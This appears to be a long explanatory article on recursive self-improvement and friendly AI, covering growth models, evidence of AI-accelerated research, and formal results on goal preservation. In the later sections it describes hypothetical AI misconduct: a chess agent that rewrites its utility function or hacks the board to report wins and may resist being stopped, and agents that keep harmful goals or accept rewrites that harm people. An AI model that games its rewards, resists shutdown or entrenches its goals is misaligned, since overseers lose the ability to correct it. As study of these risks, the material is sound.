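# Recursive self-improvement of a friendly AI: how limits on computation and trade-offs between goals affect whether it stays friendly

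## The intelligence explosion, friendly AI and limited computation

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. An intelligence explosion, informally FOOM, is recursive self-improvement fast enough to carry an AI far past human ability in a short time. Much of the writing on the subject is about how people could give such an AI good goals before the process starts. Even if they succeed, those goals may still change during the process. The AI will replace itself many times, with limited time, computation and data for checking each replacement, and a replacement whose goals have shifted slightly will build the next one.

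Recursive self-improvement was a topic for speculation for more than half a century, but that has changed quickly. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) lists several start-ups that pursue it and notes that the large AI companies are considering it too. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and the AI did the whole job from a single prompt. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it, so the trial shows that AI can carry out many of the steps but provides little evidence about whether it can build something better than itself.

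### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

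That conclusion needs a step that Good left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before. According to Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the philosopher David Chalmers made the underlying assumption explicit, which is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next AI. If it brings less, the chain may fizzle out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) disputes Good's "unquestionably" because returns may diminish or the loop may hit a bottleneck.

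Recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its own ability to improve. Yampolskiy's example of self-modification without improvement is a computer virus that rewrites its code to escape detection. Other software does improve, for instance by tuning its own parameters, but its method of tuning them stays the same.

Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, explain what counts as recursive using the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could change how it works by adding an instruction to its own prompt to run tests first. It could change how it learns by revising the rule it uses to pick examples for its next round of training. Pu and colleagues call the process recursive only when the agent also rewrites the procedure that revises such rules, and then uses the new procedure in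 later rounds. Ord uses the term much more loosely, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the "self" that improves can be a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The looser sense is enough for the question of goals, since an AI can lose good goals in any rewrite inherited by its successor, the next version that it builds or chooses.

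### From the explosion to friendly AI

In the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected machines to lead to either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good's 1965 paper contains the well-known remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many retellings drop this condition. Good did not explain in either remark how a good aim would pass from one machine to the next.

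Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made friendly AI a problem in its own right. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided the work into three tasks, ranked by theoretical difficulty. Keeping a fixed target in a goal system that modifies itself seemed relatively straightforward. Choosing something good for the AI to do was about midway in difficulty. The hardest task was designing a framework for the target that would not automatically lead the AI to wipe out the human species. This ranking looks less secure when the AI has limited resources.

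In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) defined friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". They thought that an AI might need to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic effect. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, and nothing repaired the damage, the goals would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving all the changes. Raising that to 99 percent would require a risk per change of about one in a hundred million. Real risks would not be independent or equal, but the calculation illustrates how small the risk per change must be when an AI rewrites itself many times.

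A friendly AI need not be weak or willing to share power. During the 2008 debate over the speed of self-improvement, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that the term concerned an AI's ultimate values and its behaviour, and that a mind more powerful than every rival could still be friendly.

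Friendliness does not require fixed values. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine that the ancient Greeks had built AI and fixed their own values in it, including their acceptance of slavery. They mention a proposal to give the AI a method for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. Such an AI could revise its opinions about what is good and remain friendly. This makes a loss of friendliness harder to spot, because a changed opinion is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

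### How a friendly AI could stop being friendly

The danger to an AI that starts out with good goals takes the form of a chain:

1. People build a first version with good goals.
2. That version proposes a rewrite of itself.
3. It judges the rewrite with the time, computation and data it has.
4. It adopts the rewrite, which becomes its successor.
5. The successor proposes and judges a rewrite in its turn.

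A generation is one pass from a version of the AI to its successor, and goal drift is a gradual change in the AI's effective goals over generations. Pu and colleagues describe today's systems with nearly the same cycle: diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it, implementing it, and repeating.

Proposing a rewrite does no harm by itself, although a hurried search may turn up only flawed candidates. The decisive mistake happens when the AI approves a rewrite without understanding how it affects the AI's goals. An agent with good goals has a reason to refuse a rewrite that would replace them, but in making this argument for goal preservation, Yudkowsky and colleagues assume that the AI correctly foresees the results of its own changes. Adopting the rewrite puts the mistake into effect, and can add a new one if the code that runs differs from the code that the AI examined.

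Repetition makes this worse than an ordinary software bug, because each successor judges the next rewrite by its own goals and with its own methods of checking. If the last rewrite damaged its goals, it may see nothing to repair, and if its methods were damaged, it may be unable to catch errors even with its goals intact. Pu and colleagues warn of something similar in current systems, where a change to the mechanism of improvement may invalidate the results of earlier checks.

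An AI may also be unfriendly before it starts to rewrite itself. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trained to make humans smile ends up with a utility function that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. It might preserve this goal perfectly through every rewrite. This failure needs a different remedy, because checking successors more carefully would only help the AI keep a goal that is fatal to people.

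The distinction between the two failures matters in practice because, if an AI's goals were going to decay, people who inspected the goals of its first version would find nothing wrong with them. The defect would lie in its ability to judge rewrites. As a matter of definition, though, the two failures can fairly be treated as one. Conitzer points out that if people set the process going and take no further part in it, the initial system either is aligned with humanity or is not. On that view, an AI whose goals decay was defective from the start and never a friendly AI, since its goals did not stay good as it grew more capable.

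### Utility, discounting and bounded agents

Researchers use concepts from economics to describe more exactly how an AI judges a rewrite of itself. One is the utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. For example, an AI that runs a town's water supply might measure each day's utility as the share of households that get clean water. The present version reaches 95 percent of them, so a day is worth 0.95. It has found a rewrite that would reach 99 percent if the code is sound, but the code may contain a flaw that makes the successor count and supply only half the households. Under the original utility function, a day would then be worth about 0.50.

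The AI does not know whether the flaw is there, so it compares expected utilities, each of which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If the AI puts the chance of the flaw at 5 percent, a day under the rewrite has an expected utility of 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 0.97. That is higher than 0.95, so the AI should adopt the rewrite. If the chance is 20 percent, the result is about 0.89 and the AI should keep its present code. The break-even point is near 8 percent. The decision depends on an estimate that the AI can improve only by spending time and computation on checks. If it adopts the flawed code, the successor will measure its performance on half the town and conclude that it is performing well.

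So far, all days in the example have counted equally. Most formal models include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward's value by this number once for each step until the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.9 per day, a perfect day ten days from now counts about 35% as much as a perfect day today. With a factor of 0.99, it counts about 90% as much.

The discount factor can determine whether the AI adopts a rewrite. Suppose the AI is certain that the flaw is present and that it will lie dormant for the first 30 days. With a factor of 0.9, the discounted gain from those 30 days is about 0.38 and the discounted loss over all later days is about 0.19, so the AI adopts the rewrite even though it knows this will cut off half the town. With a factor of 0.99, the gain is about 1 and the loss about 33, so it refuses. The AI with the lower factor calculates correctly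 but gives the later days less weight than the townspeople would.

A bounded agent is one that cannot always find the best action because its time, memory, computation or knowledge is limited. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use a slightly broader notion, with four kinds of imperfection. In terms of the water supply:

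- The AI does not always choose the best action, even by its own utility function and beliefs.
- Its utility function differs a little from what people want.
- It has inaccurate beliefs about the world, such as a 5 percent estimate for a flaw whose real probability is 20 percent.
- It uses the wrong discount factor.

These imperfections do not all have the same effect on an agent that can rewrite itself, as Tětek and colleagues go on to prove.

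### Why more computing power does not remove the limits

It is tempting to suppose that an AI far beyond human ability would have no such trouble, because it could work out the best choice exactly. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has written on the motives of self-improving systems, estimated what that would cost. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, considers an agent that acts over N steps. At each step it receives one of S possible inputs and takes one of A possible actions. There are Sᴺ possible sequences of inputs and Aᴺ possible sequences of actions. An agent that works by brute force considers every combination of the two, and needs roughly N operations to run through each. The total is on the order of

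N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ

operations. With ten steps, ten inputs and ten actions, that comes to 10 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰, or 10²¹.

A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s, would finish in about 17 minutes. Planning twenty steps would take 2 × 10⁴¹ operations, which would keep the same machine running for some six million billion years. Each further step multiplies the work by a little more than a hundred, so a computer a million times faster could plan only about three steps further ahead. This example is also simplified to ten inputs and ten actions, while a single camera image can take vastly more than ten forms.

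The count applies to brute force, and many problems have a structure that allows methods needing much less computation. If only a small number of situations can ever arise, and each depends only on the one before and the action taken, an agent can work backwards from the last step, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Good approximations may serve an AI well nearly all the time, but judging a successor is hard to approximate because the AI has to estimate how a system more capable than itself will act over a long future, including which further rewrites that system will approve.

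Omohundro expects the design of agents to change as their resources grow, from simple reflexes to learning, deliberation, self-improvement and finally full rationality. If this ordering is right, an AI in the middle of improving itself is still a bounded agent. In the slides for *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), Omohundro models a limited mind as the product of a rational designer, who picks the system with the highest expected utility from all those that fit within given bounds on space and time. In recursive self-improvement, the designer is the previous version of the AI, which is itself bounded when it makes this choice.

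## How fast self-improvement can run and what limits it

When AI does AI research, better AI gets more research done, which speeds up progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Economists have long used a simple growth model to weigh these two effects, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to AI.

### The growth model

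One way to measure the quality of an AI's software, A, is by how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700. By that measure, A doubled roughly every nine months.

Let R be research effort, meaning all the work that people and AI put into improving the software. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

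R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for instance because researchers working side by side duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from the same effort to 0.71 times its previous value.

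With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises. AI companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. If AI does the research, R can rise without hiring. Suppose better software also reduces the computation each AI needs, so that doubling A lets twice as many AI researchers work on the same chips. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

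The table shows what this means when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |

At β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. Real software can't improve without limit, so the formula must stop applying before then. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

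At β = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, even though AI does all the research. So full automation doesn't prevent self-improvement from slowing down, contrary to what Good concluded.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and below 1 its effects die away. In the simple model here, the ratio λ/β plays that role. An AI system can pass the threshold before anybody notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast below it, for instance because a company is buying a lot of chips. Measuring the speed of progress at AI companies therefore does not directly reveal which side of the threshold they are on.

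### Computation as a bottleneck

The model so far leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests take a great deal of computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore make research effort depend on two inputs, labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K). How much a shortage of computing power slows self-improvement depends on how well labour can replace it.

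Suppose that they replace each other poorly, and that research effort follows the rule

R = 2KL / (K + L)

With K fixed at 1, one unit of labour gives an R of 1, ten units give about 1.8 and a hundred give about 1.98. No amount of labour brings R to 2. Once R is close to this cap, additional AI researchers have almost nothing to do except wait for experiments to finish. Growth then slows in the same way as with a fixed human workforce. At β = 0.5, each doubling eventually takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so the explosion that would have finished in 41 months no longer happens.

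An intermediate case is R = √(KL), where a hundred times the labour gives ten times the research. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the benefit of extra AI labour exactly cancels the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and A keeps doubling every 12 months. The condition that λ must exceed β applies in its original form only if labour replaces computation more easily than this.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is 0.5 in the capped example and 1 in the intermediate one. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

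One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If a new training method halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. K, counted in experiments, then rises along with A, which raises the cap on R and restores the 41-month explosion.

A gain in efficiency lets a company run more experiments with the same computation if researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments of the same kind. It doesn't if they have to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that the gain stretches the computation for research and the computation for the best models in equal proportion. As the best models improve, experiments near their level need more computation, so the company can run no more of them than before.

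Researchers could get around limits on computing power by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. Some evidence suggests this is difficult. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that training became 2.5 times as efficient per year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale, so small experiments may miss much of what matters. The paper also offers a more optimistic explanation: researchers found methods suited to large scale because their employers kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they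 might have looked for and found different methods.

Computation is only one of several possible bottlenecks. AI may run short of good training data or lack judgement about which ideas are worth testing. It may also be able to improve only some parts of its software. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if it reduces that process's computation to zero, the total falls only by half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", which looks like an explosion at first and then stalls.

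### Estimates of the returns

If progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates both rates from historical data. Training efficiency roughly tripled each year, and so did research staff and computing power, so the ratio is about 1. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, that ratio would put self-improvement near the threshold between slowing down and continually speeding up.

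This figure is highly uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 2.5 times (for the initial phase of training, at the largest scale) to 10 times (for the whole process of making a model). If research effort triples each year, these correspond to ratios of about 0.8 and 2.1. The same paper cites studies, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought, that found past software progress would not accelerate without AI feeding back into research.

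Evidence on whether labour can replace computation is no clearer. Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computation became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58 when they measured computation directly, which means that labour replaces computation easily. When they instead counted experiments near the scale of the best models, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

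Averaging these two numbers would be a mistake, because they are based on different questions about what a researcher needs, and both rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training its models, every year. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI later estimated that experiments made up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the pessimistic estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio also varied over time.

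*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different method, which doesn't require knowing exactly how people, AI and chips combine. It relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many AI benchmarks into one scale. A doubling of A is worth about 4.5 points on this scale. By the paper's calculation, growth can sustain itself without more people or chips only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which works out to 9 percent per point. At this rate, a doubling of A multiplies research effort by about 1.5, but keeping up the pace would require a factor of 2.

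So the loop was probably not yet self-sustaining, especially since the fourfold gain is likely an overestimate. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the return per point seems to be rising. In a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's economists wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

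### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same quantities in 2008, when they had almost no data on AI. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours.

Yudkowsky took human evolution as a sign that returns to a better mind do not diminish steeply. Natural selection worked in much the same way on the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, and the human brain is only a few times larger, yet humans can do vastly more. He also argued that human researchers had never been able to redesign their own brains, so the history of technology is little guide to what happens when the researcher itself improves. In his view, a process with such strong feedback should either level off or explode, because steady growth would require an unlikely balance. In the growth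 model, λ would have to equal β almost exactly.

Hanson argued from economic history that growth had sped up dramatically a few times, with farming and again with industry, and that each time the gains came from a vast number of small innovations that spread between people and places. He saw no reason to expect one AI project to produce enough of these to outgrow the rest of the world, which would also be innovating and could buy or copy the project's discoveries. His example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. The team made important inventions but did not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the tools improved only a small part of the work, because the team's brains stayed the same.

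Hanson thought machine intelligence might bring a new era in which the world economy doubled every few weeks. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether the growth would be concentrated in one place. This matters for friendly AI because if many systems improve together, no single system's goals determine the outcome, and people may be able to use some AIs to check others.

In 2014, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam argued more directly against an intelligence explosion. He said that designing a mind probably gets harder much faster than the mind's ability increases, so each round of self-improvement achieves less than the last. In effect, he claimed that β is larger than λ. He also observed that a chip company is already something like a superhuman intelligence, with thousands of engineers who use its latest chips to design the next ones, and that no such company has undergone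 an intelligence explosion.

AI development since then has looked more like Hanson's picture in some respects. Several companies are close to one another in capability, and progress has come from large amounts of data and computation along with many small improvements. But Yudkowsky was mostly talking about a stage when AI does the research, and evidence about that stage has only recently begun to appear.

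### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that by May 2026, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

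Researchers disagree about how much more research results from writing eight times as much code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, ran several standard economic models and found that in every one, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

The estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining the exact question or how long people spent on it.

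Anthropic also tested how much its models could speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, AI agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

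These tasks have a clear score. Evidence on the models' judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments because one of its researchers had made a bad choice, and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

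Tests outside Anthropic found a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The people who had written the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

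*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgement among the agents' current limitations. More targeted training, or better software around the model, might overcome these limitations. Even then, progress could slow because of limits on computation, the need to collect data from real-world experiments, or bottlenecks that nobody has recognised because they don't limit progress today.

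The best evidence suggests that AI can noticeably speed up the overall pace of AI development even if it is still poor at open-ended research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work, internal company data and about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

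Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main measurement of a 1.9-times acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below half. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in the computation used to train models did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument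 is about the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computation for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, quadrupling labour alone makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both labour and experimental computation makes it four times as fast, so it would be wrong to credit AI with the whole fourfold speedup.

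Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to what must be happening to the researchers:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computation for training. If only software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps by 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.
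2. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup of labour is the square of the speedup of software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour by now, maybe 10 times as much.

On Cotra's figures, a roughly tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, so bottlenecks already limit it strongly. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with the tenfold figure. That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, though, and if Tadepalli is right about experimental computation, AI may have sped up researchers much less.

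Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of research. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

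Many forecasters did not expect this so soon. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts' median estimate was a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective computation (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029, and a group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Extrapolations have since become bolder. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

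The evidence does not establish that the loop is above the threshold and will stay there, as a naive extrapolation assumes. A doubled pace is consistent with the early stage of an explosion, but also with a growth spurt that ends once AI has sped up everything it can. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason to take the faster scenario seriously.

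### How speed affects the time for checking

A friendly AI that improves quickly has less time to check each successor. Suppose it builds one successor for every doubling of A, and take the accelerating case with β = 0.5. It has 12 months for the first generation, 3 months for the fifth and about 11 days for the eleventh. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good, take nearly 40 of the 41 months. All later generations must fit into the remaining five or six weeks. If the AI builds several successors per doubling, each gets even less time.

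Suppose that a proper check takes three months and that work on the next successor cannot start until it is finished. From the sixth generation on, the check takes longer than the doubling would have taken. If the AI still insists on the full check, it can double at most once every three months, so the explosion becomes steady exponential growth at best. This limit is the same whether the AI chooses to wait or people force it to. To go faster, the AI has to use a shorter check, and the full check slows it most in the generations where its abilities are changing fastest.

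Better AI may also check faster, in which case the time needed would shrink along with the doubling time. But the system being checked also becomes more capable, and any work people do stays at human speed. Anthropic already finds that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. It has added an automated reviewer, which it found would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

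## When a self-modifying AI keeps its goals, and how small errors break the guarantee

Careful checks on successors protect an AI's good goals only if the AI wants its successors to share them. According to a well-known argument, an AI would want this whatever its goals are. Researchers have proved a version of this claim for an agent that never makes mistakes, but the proof fails if the agent makes even very small ones.

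### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that when an agent changes its own software, it affects everything it will do afterwards. A faster algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence, and a changed goal does damage for just as long, judged by its current goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. If the agent can foresee this change, it judges the futures with and without it by its present goal, and refuses the change because it would lead to books being burned. Omohundro expects nearly all sufficiently capable systems to reason this way, with three unusual exceptions.

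The argument doesn't depend on the goal being good. A friendly AI would have a safeguard that nobody had to build, but an AI with a harmful goal would keep that goal for the same reason.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she works towards her goal on the first day and stops painting on the second, when she no longer has the goal.

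A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without keeping the goal. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and claim only that abandoning it isn't irrational.

How an AI scores the future matters more for predicting what it will do than the dispute about the word "irrational". An AI that scores the second day by the goal it has on the first will press the button, while one that scores each day by the goal it will have on that day has no reason to. Both designs are possible, so whether an AI preserves its goal depends on which one people build.

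### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied these designs mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and picks the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any course of events. After the environment responds, the new policy determines both the agent's next action and the policy that will follow it. An agent can stay the same by picking its current policy again.

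In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead. The two versions are nearly equivalent because every policy is optimal under some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to whatever the policy does.

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts each later step by another factor of γ (gamma). Its total discounted utility is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99 and 10 if γ is 0.9.

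Everitt and colleagues use the example of an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward each turn, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either player has just won. A bug in the interface lets the AI type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

To put numbers on this, suppose that γ is 0.99, that the AI earns 0.6 per turn on average when it tries to win, and that it would earn 0.1 per turn if it stopped trying. The change takes effect from the next turn. Three kinds of agent would value it differently:

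| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act in future | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Makes no difference here | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 60 | 10.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its future self would then always be satisfied. Theorem 14 in the paper proves that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for such an agent in every situation. After the switch, the AI has no reason to play good chess. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it can keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

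The ignorant agent judges the future by its current goal, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even after a rewrite. It therefore values every rewrite exactly as much as no rewrite (Theorem 15), so it may make a disastrous one by accident. A Mars rover that damages its own computer by driving into a rock has also modified itself, and an ignorant rover would not account for that damage in its plans.

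The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly by its current goal if it changed its utility function, so it leaves the function alone. Theorem 16 generalizes this result. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally, and a possible replacement would act worse than the original policy after some response from the environment. The agent gives every response a probability above zero, so this flaw makes the expected value of choosing the replacement lower than that of picking the original policy again. An optimal agent therefore won't choose the replacement, so the next policy is optimal too. The same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

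Hibbard (2012) had already proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard's agent never changes its policy, but this is partly because Hibbard assumes that it makes a change only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose freely between equally good options and show that it still does no harm. Their result is more useful for safety because it covers everything an optimal agent might do.

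### What the safe result assumes

Theorem 16 holds for an agent that meets strict conditions:

- It always finds the best action.
- It knows exactly what each possible rewrite would make it do.
- It judges the future by its current utility function.
- Rewrites have no direct effect on the world, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes them.
- Nobody else can change its program.

Everitt and colleagues say it is important to relax the second condition. Under the first condition, the agent already finds the best action, so it can modify itself as often as it likes without ever improving its performance. An AI can improve itself only if it is a bounded agent, and the theorem doesn't cover bounded agents.

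Even a perfect realistic agent can go wrong in ways the theorem doesn't address. The chess AI leaves its utility function alone, but it might still hack the program that runs the board to make it report a win every turn. The theorem covers the rule that turns rewards into utility, not the source of the rewards or whether the original goal was good.

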